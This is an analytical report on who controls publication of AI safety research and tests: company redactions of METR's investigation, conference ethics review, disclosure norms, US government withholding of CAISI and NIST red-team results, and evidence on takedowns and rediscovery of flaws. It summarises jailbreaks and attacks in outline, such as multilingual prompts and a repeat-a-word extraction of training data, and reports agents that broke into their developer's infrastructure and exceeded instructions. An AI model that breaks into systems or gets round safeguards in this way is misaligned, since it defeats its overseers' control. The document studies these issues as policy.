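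In principle, this was a clear improvement on approval of the whole text, because OpenAI could not cut an opinion that rested on public facts, but almost everything the three researchers learned was non-public. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the records the researchers read came from the last week of that period. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat.

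OpenAI cited intellectual property as its reason for several cuts. It removed some figures about the length of the agents' records and part of one agent's name. It also allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version of the report. The researchers paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. Most readers probably lost little from this, but a scientist who wanted to check how the agents reasoned would have much less of the original text to examine.

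The researchers also agreed on a first-page statement that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the report. If OpenAI had insisted on an important cut and refused to let them describe it in the text, they could have changed the statement to warn readers that something was missing. This safeguard is clever, but it depends on evaluators being willing to embarrass the company that gave them access.

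OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues comments as well as redactions, and they changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. They wrote in a footnote that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They said these worries had "impacted judgment calls" about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

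Time may have limited the report more than the redactions did. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Ajeya Cotra said that the team understood some important things, including how the agents had organised themselves, only on the last day. There was too much material for three people to read, so they used AI models to analyse it, but Hjalmar Wijk found these models "very credulous" about the agents' explanations. The article also quotes Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, who thought the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which the team could not investigate, was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was.

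Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, rejected trade secrets as a justification for such limits, since nuclear and aviation inspectors also deal with companies that have secrets. OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in, supported publication and set an important precedent. It invited them back twice when they said their data were incomplete, and gave them more than a thousand full records. No law required OpenAI to do any of this, whereas an inspector with legal powers does not have to worry about being invited back.

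METR had called for wider access before the report came out. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR urged developers to record serious incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead the investigations, or at least review them in depth. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved and examine the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has also tried a less intrusive arrangement with Anthropic. When METR reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report on the risks of the company's own models, Anthropic showed it the passages to be cut from the public version, and METR commented publicly on whether the cuts were appropriate.

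### Universities, conferences and preprint servers

The three researchers in the hypothetical chatbot example don't need a company lawyer's approval. If they recruit untrained volunteers for the experiment, an American university's institutional review board will check that the volunteers are safe and have given their consent. The board probably won't consider how other people might use the results, because under federal rules such boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge when they assess risk.

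Stanford University has experimented with a broader review. Since 2020, applicants for certain AI grants have had to describe how their project might harm society and what they would do about it, and the university releases the money only once a panel is satisfied. In a survey after the first round, more than half of the applicants who replied said the process had influenced their project's design. This kind of review comes early enough to change an experiment, but it only covers researchers who apply for the grant.

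Most AI researchers first encounter ethics review when they submit a paper to a conference. NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced ethics review in 2020, when it received more than 9,000 submissions. Technical reviewers flagged papers that raised ethical concerns, and ethics specialists then reviewed 13 that were otherwise strong enough to accept. The organisers rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions, such as removing offensive data or discussing the risks properly. The conference expanded the process the following year, and the number of flagged papers rose into the hundreds.

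Under the rules NeurIPS later adopted, ethics reviewers can't reject a paper themselves. They write comments, the authors reply, and the technical reviewers take both into account. In extreme cases the programme chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds however good the science is, and their decision is normally final. Authors also answer a checklist question about safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse. The checklist gives examples, such as language models and image generators, but no way to measure the risk, so two careful authors could easily give different answers about the same set of prompts.

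Much of this work concerns privacy, consent and bias, where an ethics reviewer can identify a person the authors have wronged. The danger in the chatbot paper is more speculative. A reviewer would need to know some biology to judge it, and might have only a few weeks to do so.

NeurIPS also lets authors post preprints, and about four months usually pass between its deadline and its decisions. Reviewers can still get authors to withhold unposted data, and a researcher who needs the publication for her career has a strong reason to cooperate. But if the preprint already contains the prompts, rejecting the paper mainly punishes the authors.

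Preprint servers could in theory check papers earlier. arXiv's volunteer moderators decide whether a submission fits its subject category and meets basic scholarly standards, usually within a few days. The biology server bioRxiv screens manuscripts for material that might threaten health or biosecurity, but arXiv seems to have no comparable routine check for dangerous AI research. A server that receives thousands of computer science papers a month would need many more specialists to screen them this way.

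arXiv has tightened its rules for a different reason. In October 2025 it announced that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after peer review elsewhere, because moderators could not cope with the number of them, many of which people had written with AI. As a result, an author may find it harder to post an essay arguing that chatbots are dangerous than an experiment showing how to make one misbehave.

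### Telling the developer first

Computer security conferences have clearer rules about disclosing flaws. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy expects authors who find a vulnerability to tell the people who can fix it, and its organisers have treated 45 to 90 days before publication as reasonable notice. Authors can submit before doing this, but the paper must explain what they have done or plan to do. Reviewers can reject a paper that raises serious ethical concerns.

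The symposium strengthened its review process after it was embarrassed by a paper it had accepted. For the paper, University of Minnesota researchers had sent deliberately flawed code to the volunteers who maintain Linux, to see whether they would notice. The university's review board had decided that the study did not count as research on human beings. The researchers withdrew the paper in April 2021, after the volunteers protested publicly, and the next year's symposium had a research ethics committee.

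AI researchers have borrowed the 90-day convention. In July 2023, a team that included DeepMind staff found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat one word forever, sometimes began to print text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published the full method on 28 November, which gave OpenAI a chance to respond but left the researchers in control of the date.

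Many flaws in AI don't fit this pattern well. A developer can block one prompt without removing the weakness behind it, so the same attack may work again with different wording. The prompt may also work on several companies' models, and the person who found it may not know whom to tell. Companies often forbid users from bypassing safeguards, so a researcher who reports a flaw in good faith could lose her account or face legal action.

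*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI models. A researcher would fill in a standard report giving the model and version, the steps that reproduce the flaw, and the likely harm. Developers would promise not to punish people who followed agreed rules, and would accept reports about any serious flaw, not only conventional security bugs. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer whose model might be affected, much as existing centres do for software.

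The proposal is sensible, but it leaves the deadline hard to set. A fixed deadline protects researchers from a company that keeps asking for more time. But if the weakness has no known repair, publishing after 90 days gives attackers a working method when defenders can only be warned. A centre with no commercial interest would be a better judge of when to publish than either the finder or the developer. It would also need to be trusted with a large collection of working attacks, which would be a target for theft.

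Companies can also require confidentiality when they pay people to find flaws. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could find a single prompt that made its model answer ten dangerous biology questions. Participants had to sign an agreement to keep their prompts and findings confidential. Confidentiality is easy to defend for a prompt that helps people make biological weapons, but the agreement also means that the public learns how well the safeguards performed only if OpenAI chooses to disclose it.

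| Procedure | Who reads the draft or decides | Criteria | Timing | Power | What the author can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 staged release, 2019 | OpenAI, with advice from research partners | Evidence of misuse and the risks of each size | Nine months in four steps | OpenAI could delay or stop its own release | Outsiders could replicate the model |
| MIRI's 2018 policy | MIRI's staff | Usually a specific expected benefit to safety | No deadline | Results stay private by default | Make an internal case for release |
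| Google's sensitive topics review, 2020 | Legal, policy and public relations teams | A list of topics; legal and reputational risk | Before the project starts, sometimes again before publication | Changes to the text; managers could refuse approval | No independent appeal known |
| Google DeepMind, as reported in 2025 | Several members of staff | Strategic value, among others | Six months for "strategic" papers | Delay or refusal | Persuade the reviewers |
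| OpenAI's review of METR's model evaluations, 2025–2026 | OpenAI's communications and legal staff | Sensitive information | No published deadline | Approval of the whole text | Tell readers about the review |
| OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | OpenAI | Whether information is public | During drafting | Redaction of anything non-public | Warn readers on the first page |
| NeurIPS ethics review | Ethics reviewers, then technical reviewers and chairs | A code of ethics and a checklist | About four months from deadline to decision | Conditions; rejection by the chairs in extreme cases | Reply to the ethics comments |
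| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | Reviewers and a research ethics committee | Harm to users; plans for disclosure | 45 to 90 days' notice before publication | Rejection | Explain the reasons for a different plan |
| arXiv moderation | Volunteer moderators | Subject and basic scholarly standards | Usually a few days | Refusal or a change of category | Appeal to arXiv |
| AI flaw disclosure, as proposed in 2025 | Affected developers, through a coordination centre | Seriousness of the flaw | Agreed between finder and developers | Developers can ask for time | Publish under agreed rules without punishment |

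## What happens when governments control the publication of AI safety tests?

OpenAI could cut facts from METR's reports, but METR could tell readers about the cuts. Government testers have less freedom, because the officials above them can stop a report without explaining why. In the United States, officials left one study unpublished, deleted an announcement about testing agreements and halted most public reports from the government's own testing centre. As far as outsiders can tell, they did this without classifying any test reports.

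### The study NIST left unpublished

In October 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited about 40 researchers to attack several AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The targets included Meta's Llama model and a tool for making video avatars. *WIRED* revealed the study in August 2025 and reported that the teams found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, such as by leaking personal data. Some got Llama to explain how to join terrorist groups by asking in languages such as Russian and Telugu. The teams also tested NIST's guide to AI risks and found some of its categories too vague to use.

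The researchers wrote a report on this, but NIST never published it. In *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a Williams College website, one of the participants confirms this, notes that it was January 2025 and invites readers to draw their own conclusions. People familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that NIST had wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

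The evidence that NIST withheld the report is good, but the evidence about its motive comes from anonymous sources. If those sources are right, nobody in the new administration had to give an order, because NIST's managers guessed what the administration would dislike. They may have guessed correctly. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for this kind of testing, but it also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the risk guide that the researchers had used.

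### The deleted announcement, May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let its testing centre, CAISI, examine new models before release. The web page with the announcement disappeared later that month. Its link first led to an error message and then to CAISI's home page, according to *US Commerce Dept. Quietly Deletes AI Security Testing Deal*, a Reuters story in Republic World. Reuters could not find out why the page had disappeared. In June the *Wall Street Journal* traced the removal to White House officials, who were still working on an executive order about testing.

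NIST's deleted announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is still available on a press release site. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none. These details seem unlikely to help an attacker. The White House more likely wanted to keep its options open until the president had signed the order. The deletion brought the agreements back into the news and made an ordinary press release look sensitive.

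### The halt on public reports, June 2026

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. The halt was supposed to last while agencies carried out an order Trump had just signed, according to the *Journal*'s report in Hindustan Times. The report's unnamed sources described a struggle over who would control testing, and some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI kept testing models for the government, so officials could still read its findings.

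Despite the halt, NIST released an assessment on 17 July of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable model of its kind when it was released. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, since the president's 2025 plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of them. CAISI does not seem to have published a similar report on an American model after June.

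The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), nevertheless includes results for American models. One benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with some of its safeguards off, reached 57.2 per cent of the possible milestones, and GLM-5.2 reached 21.4 per cent. CAISI also counted how often GLM-5.2 answered 30 malicious hacking requests, with and without published tricks for getting round refusals. It described the types of request but did not publish the requests themselves or its biology questions. In the terms used earlier, CAISI published the fact and an outline of the method, but withheld the artefact.

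Officials do not appear to have removed CAISI's older work. NIST's website still carried the GLM-5.2 assessment in early August, and its *CAISI Research Blog* still listed earlier posts in June. No public account describes anyone classifying or recalling an assessment after CAISI released it.

### The confidential framework and the lawsuit

By early August the White House had completed a framework for the voluntary model reviews in Trump's June order, but it did not publish it. Neither the administration nor the companies have to disclose the results, or even whether a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model and called the process "productive". Without seeing the framework, outsiders could not tell what standard the reviewers had applied to Astra.

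On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that officials were choosing, without any law from Congress, which companies could release models and which customers could use them.

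The first release of records, in mid-September, ran to 132 pages, but officials had blanked out nearly all of them. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, found little in the records beyond the names of two White House officials who had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four things: the framework, the identity of the "trusted partners" who could use models early, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms of a related programme for reporting software flaws. On 30 October the government refused to release any of it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the group. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release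 Review Framework* (2026), from the little-known news site Bot Mutiny, summarises the government's list of what it withheld.

| Records withheld | Pages | The government's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May, which bears on the scheme's legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
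| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The list supports part of the group's complaint. The 28 messages told AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access to a model, so officials had some say over who received it, even though the scheme was voluntary.

The national security exemption covers only information that officials have properly classified. Yet in September a White House spokesperson reportedly dismissed the lawsuit, saying that information does not have to go to everyone just because it is unclassified. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, which relayed this remark, reported that a benchmark for deciding which models need review was classified but the framework was not.

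The framework may quote the classified benchmark, or officials may have classified the framework after Protect Democracy asked for it. Obama's order allows classification after a request if the agency's head, deputy head or a designated senior official directs it for each document individually. The government's letter doesn't settle the question. It warns of "grave damage" to national security, but the order's terms are "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret information and "serious damage" for secret information. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims.

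Even classifying the framework late would not have been retroactive in the sense used here, because it had never been public. The framework also contains rules for testing, not test results.

### The centre under its new name

On 29 September Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). This probably explains why CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

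By November the U.S. centre for AI safety had stopped publishing research and had no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) also noted that Congress had asked in August why the reports had stopped. Some people thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence, but critics feared officials would soften its findings to suit the industry.

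The centre still published advice. On 16 October it joined the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in issuing ten practices for handling AI agents that exceed their instructions, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies told companies to expect agents to find misconfigurations frequently. The guidance is useful, but it doesn't replace test results, because a company buying an agent can't use it to find out which ones misbehave most.

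Cairncross lost his job later in November, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. It was unclear whether his successor, Kirsten Davies, would let the centre publish assessments again.

### How Britain's institute publishes

UK AISI has published more of its work, though it has never promised to publish everything. In early 2024, it said it would release selected results but withhold sensitive and proprietary information. It would also keep some methods confidential, because developers who knew the tests could prepare their models for them.

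In May 2024 the institute reported that basic tricks could get past the safeguards of all five models it had tested, which it did not name. Later that year it published joint reports with its American counterpart on two named models, Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models but presented most results as general trends. The report shows how quickly models are improving at hacking, but not which company has the weakest safeguards.

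The institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect. CAISI used it for parts of the GLM-5.2 assessment, so outsiders can examine some of the tools used for a report even when they can't see the test questions.

The institute tells developers what it found so that they can repair safeguards, sometimes before release. It does not appear to have published a rule on whether developers may also read drafts of its public reports, or what happens if they object. A company that lends the institute an unreleased model has an obvious reason to ask to see the draft. METR disclosed more on this point in its note about OpenAI's right of approval than the institute routinely tells its readers.

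The British institute may publish more than CAISI partly because it has more money. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. British law doesn't explain the difference, because the institute belongs to a government department and ministers could tell it to stop, just as the White House told CAISI.

The institute also depends on American companies for access to their models. In September 2026, US officials reportedly asked AI companies to hold new models back from British testers. Such a request would also limit what the institute can publish, because it can't report on a model it can't access. It could still test a model after release, but by then customers would already be using it, and the institute might not get a version without safeguards. Altman said that month that working closely with the American and British institutes would become more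 important. Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) that outsiders did not know whether the confidential framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Nuclear tests

Nuclear weapons are the one subject where a statute largely determines what testers may publish. Information about their design is legally secret from the moment it is created, so an AI company can't hire physicists to check its chatbot's bomb designs and then publish the correct ones. Anthropic has worked since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA specialists question Anthropic's models and judge whether the answers would help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

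Even a test score can be sensitive. If the NNSA told Anthropic that a particular answer about bomb design was right, it would confirm the design, much as the government's lawsuit made Howard Morland's 1979 article more credible. Anthropic explained in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) that the NNSA gives it only high-level metrics and guidance, and that Anthropic does not publish the results. The company can therefore learn that a model needs stronger safeguards without learning which answer worried the specialists.

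The two organisations have found a way to publish some related work. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from a harmless one about topics such as nuclear power or medicine. Anthropic used the list to write artificial prompts and to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into the two groups. In August 2025 it reported that in a preliminary test the classifier had flagged about 95 per cent of the dangerous prompts and none of the harmless ones. Real conversations may be harder to classify than artificial prompts. Outsiders also can't check whether the NNSA chose the right signs, or how much information about bombs the model could give in the first place.

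The findings can still circulate within the government. The Energy Department belongs to a testing taskforce that CAISI convenes, which had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. A cleared official at another agency may therefore be able to question the NNSA's judgement, even though an independent physicist cannot.

This secrecy has a firmer legal basis than the halt on CAISI's reports. Congress defined the subject it covers, and a company knows before the test that it won't be able to publish the details. No equivalent statute covers tests of hacking or biology, so what the public learns about those depends much more on the officials in charge.

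### Does the secrecy protect anyone?

Officials have good reasons to withhold some findings. Their testers work with unreleased models and look for ways around safeguards, so a complete report might contain a working attack. Repairs also take time and can cause new problems. In November the *Wall Street Journal* reported outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies after they patched flaws that AI had found. The NSA's reported request to pause cryptography research was also based on a need for time. A Semafor columnist added that early access to models gives the government a head start on new methods of attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway.

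The list of trusted partners could be sensitive too, because knowing which companies already had access could help a foreign spy steal an unreleased model. The government's stated reason was slightly different: the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes.

These arguments apply to particular details, often for a limited time. They don't explain why officials removed the May announcement, which contained no findings. They also don't justify stopping every assessment of American models, because the GLM-5.2 report showed that CAISI could publish scores while withholding dangerous questions. Some scores may also be sensitive, because a rival government might use a sudden jump to decide which model to steal. But officials have not publicly made that argument about any particular report.

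Critics complain that the public has to take officials' word for what the tests found. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, lifted the June restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because, he said, the company had addressed the government's concerns. Without a published test, outsiders could not check whether the models had been too dangerous in June or had become safe enough by July.

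Some evidence suggests political influence on CAISI, but no one has identified a finding that officials altered. The White House reportedly forced out a new CAISI director in April because he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. In 2025 Lutnick promoted a CAISI report on the Chinese company DeepSeek by declaring that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. But CAISI's report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was not especially hostile. In CAISI's tests, published attacks never hijacked the model, and it resisted such attacks better than the other Chinese models CAISI had tested.

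Which evaluations the centre publishes may matter more than how it words them. In the DeepSeek evaluation, the company's most secure model answered 94 per cent of malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8 per cent for American models. That comparison is useful and may be entirely accurate, but if the centre publishes full assessments only of Chinese models, readers will learn much less about the faults of the American models that most of them use.

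Publication also lets outsiders correct mistakes. CAISI disclosed that its scores on one coding benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', and that GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10 per cent worse in mathematics without a special prompt from Z.ai. Anyone with enough computing power can download the model, repeat the public tests and dispute the results. Outsiders cannot check the classified benchmark that helps decide which models need review, so a mistake in it could go unnoticed for a long time.

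The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety testing, in which the government crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. The comparison is imperfect because a detailed account of a failed safeguard might help someone break it, whereas a crash rating doesn't teach anyone how to cause a crash. It works better as a case for publishing the rules of the tests and their legal basis. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns on digital rights, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. The government may have an ordinary claim to keep its lawyers' advice private, but that is separate from a claim that disclosure would help an attacker.

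## How strong is the case against control after publication?

Officials could halt CAISI's reports because CAISI's staff worked for them. A paper that strangers have already copied is harder to control, and critics of late control argue that trying usually does more harm than good. They make five claims:

1. Copies survive where the controller can't reach them.
2. The order confirms that the material matters and draws attention to it.
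3. The people who obey are mostly defenders and honest researchers.
4. Others will find the same result, so secrecy buys only limited time.
5. The threat of a recall discourages later safety work.

An order to restrict published research has limited effect because copies survive and others can rediscover the findings. It can also do harm by drawing attention to the work, being obeyed unevenly and discouraging researchers. Someone who accepts all five claims could still support a takedown that keeps a dangerous file from a few people and does almost no harm.

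### Copies out of reach

Officials must recover every copy of a document to recall it completely, and their chances fall quickly as copies multiply. Suppose they have a 95 per cent chance of recovering each copy, independent of the others. At that rate, which is invented and generous, they would recover all of ten copies about 60 per cent of the time, but all of a hundred less than 1 per cent of the time.

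The cases since 2019 are consistent with this reasoning. Researchers kept using two face datasets after their creators withdrew them, and Meta's takedown notices did not stop people from sharing LLaMA.

However, a would-be attacker may not find a surviving copy. A novice who wants the prompts from the invented chatbot paper may give up after a broken link and two dead mirrors, even though fifty people still have the folder on their drives. Officials don't need to recover every copy if they only want fewer people to get the material.

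This is a good reply, but it leaves takedowns with a narrower purpose. A foreign intelligence service that follows AI research will probably have saved the paper within a week of publication. A later takedown mostly affects people who had not seen the paper or had not saved it. They are probably less capable on average, although a less capable person with a set of working prompts may be who the authors were worried about.

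### Attention

An order to remove a paper gives journalists a story. It also suggests that someone with inside knowledge takes the paper seriously, much as the US government's affidavit did for Howard Morland's article in *The Progressive*. In 2013 France's domestic intelligence agency reportedly pressed a volunteer to delete a French Wikipedia article about a military radio station. He deleted it, but another volunteer restored it. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2017) notes that the page became the most viewed on the site. The agency failed to keep the article obscure, but most of the new readers were presumably just curious, and page views don't measure harm to the station.

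Hobbs and Roberts studied a much larger case, the Chinese government's blocking of Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. People in mainland China could then reach Instagram only through a tool such as a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through a computer abroad. Hobbs and Roberts collected about 419,000 posts from September and October that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. In this sample, the average number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 before the block to 3,376 after it, so about 53 per cent carried on. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to 6th among iPhone downloads in China.

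The block on Instagram backfired in one sense, because people who had installed a VPN to look at photographs could also open Twitter, Facebook and banned Wikipedia pages, and some began to read about politics there. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. But they found no Streisand effect, in which censoring something makes it more popular. Instagram lost nearly half its active users in China.

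Other evidence from China suggests that small obstacles stop most people. When Hobbs and Roberts were writing, the authorities did not punish people for using VPNs, and a competent user could get one without much trouble. Yet earlier studies had estimated that only 3 to 15 per cent of Chinese internet users got round the blocks. Hobbs and Roberts estimated from their Twitter sample that an internet user in Hong Kong, where Twitter was not blocked, was about 65 times as likely to tweet on a given day as one on the mainland. Users in both places could turn to Chinese alternatives such as Weibo, so these alone don't explain the gap.

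Margaret Roberts told Stanford CIS, a centre that studies internet law, that most internet users are impatient, so making information slightly harder to reach can have a big effect on what they read. She also said that visible censorship can draw people towards banned information because it suggests that the government has something to hide. These findings are compatible because censorship makes people curious only if they notice it, and a dead link is easier to mistake for neglect than a lawsuit or a threatening letter.

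The critics' case is therefore strong against conspicuous orders and much weaker against quiet ones. But an order against a safety paper is unlikely to stay quiet if the researchers object. The three university researchers could tell a journalist the same afternoon. A host could remove the folder without explanation, but the secret withdrawals at the National Archives show how badly people react when they find out later.

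The Chinese figures may not carry over to AI papers. Hobbs and Roberts expect more people to get round a block when it interrupts a daily habit and leaves no close substitute, as the Instagram block did. Hardly anyone has a habit of reading a particular AI paper, so a dead link might deter a larger share of its readers. But someone planning an attack has a stronger motive to get round a block than an Instagram user does. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, found that the pandemic motivated people to get round censorship to find information about it. If officials removed a safety paper just after a widely reported AI incident, they would probably face more determined readers than at a quiet time.

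### Who obeys

Classifying the missile auditor's published recommendations hampered Congress more than it hampered any adversary. Abel points out that this is odd, because the Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in debate, even if they reveal secrets. Members could therefore have read the recommendations aloud. Abel suggested changing House and Senate rules to deal with the problem.

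A takedown of the invented paper would probably affect people just as unevenly. A programmer whose company builds products on the chatbot would stop using the paper if the company's lawyers told her to, and a university that depends on government grants might tell its staff to delete their copies. But someone planning to make a pathogen has already decided to break a far more serious law, so a takedown probably wouldn't stop them from using the paper.

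Even without a legal threat, the people who get past obstacles to access tend to be the most motivated. People who kept using Instagram after the block had generally received more likes and comments there than those who stopped. Before the block, mainland users who posted on Twitter in Chinese were more interested in politics and technology than those who posted on Weibo.

Still, people often give up a search for reasons unrelated to obeying the law. Someone with a passing interest in poisons may be too lazy to look further after finding a broken link. Defenders may also need the public copy less than critics suppose. If the researchers practised coordinated disclosure, the chatbot's developer has had all the material for months.

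Sharing the material privately protects only the defenders whom the researchers thought to contact. Another company's model may have the same weakness, or an unknown student may be able to devise a better fix. Managed access can help them, but only if they know the material exists. Critics are probably right that obeying restrictions hinders defenders more than attackers, but how much more depends on how many defenders already have what they need.

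### How soon others find the same thing

Keeping a paper from an attacker achieves little once they have made the same discovery independently. Nobody has good figures on how soon this happens in AI safety research. Two 2017 studies looked at a similar question, how often software flaws are independently rediscovered, and got very different answers.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Nearly all were of high or critical severity. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if records showed that a second party had independently reported it. People rarely report a flaw once a fix is public. The rediscovery rate was 12.7 per cent overall, 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries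 came within a month of the first report.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied just over 200 software flaws that a private group had collected for use in attacks. After a year, others had publicly disclosed about 5.7 per cent of them, CyberScoop reported. On average, a flaw took 6.9 years to become public.

| Flaws studied | Found by others within three months | Within a year | Over 14 years |
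|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (Herr and colleagues) | 9.5% | about 10% | not measured |
| Android (Herr and colleagues) | 20.2% | 21.9% | not measured |
| Private collection (RAND) | 0.87% | 5.7% | 40% |

By RAND's figures, someone else would publicly disclose fewer than one in a hundred flaws during a 90-day embargo, whereas by the Android figures, someone else would report one in five.

Much of the gap comes from differences in the flaws each team studied. Herr and colleagues used flaws that people had found and reported to the software's makers, so their sample probably includes many that are fairly easy to find. RAND's flaws came from specialists who wanted to exploit them and had good reason to prefer ones nobody else would notice. RAND's data also came from a single group, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection was small and possibly idiosyncratic.

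Both studies probably missed some rediscoveries. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected in The Intercept (2017) that RAND could count only flaws that became public, while critics worry about those that criminals and rival governments find and keep secret. The study by Herr and colleagues had the same limitation. Its first version also wrongly counted as rediscoveries some duplicates that Google's automatic testing system had generated or that one person had submitted twice. Correcting this lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points. Herr and colleagues also removed an estimate, still in the abstract of the July version, that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the previously unknown flaws that attackers use each year.

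AI has probably made both sets of figures out of date for some kinds of flaw. In April 2026 Willison (2026) quoted Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Tarreau said that reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, and that most were now correct. Duplicate reports were arriving daily, which had never happened before. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, wrote that duplicates were arriving within the few days it took to merge a fix (greg k-h, 2026). In May the developer Douglas Bagnall estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, had been reported more than once (Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*).

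A simple calculation shows how this could happen. If *n* people search independently and each has a probability *p* of finding a flaw in a given period, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If six people search independently and each has a 1 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is about 6 per cent, close to RAND's yearly figure. With a hundred searchers, it is about 63 per cent. AI can increase both the number of searchers and each one's chance of success. But people who give similar instructions to the same model aren't searching independently. They will tend to find and miss the same flaws, so rediscovery may become very common for flaws that current models find easily and stay rare for the rest.

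The Linux kernel's developers responded with a new rule in their documentation that anyone who used AI to find a bug should treat it as public, because several researchers often find such bugs on the same day. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, argues that defenders should refuse embargoes for these bugs if secrecy slows the repair, since they can't know who else has used the same tool and said nothing. Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, points out that independent discovery was already breaking embargoes before AI tools existed.

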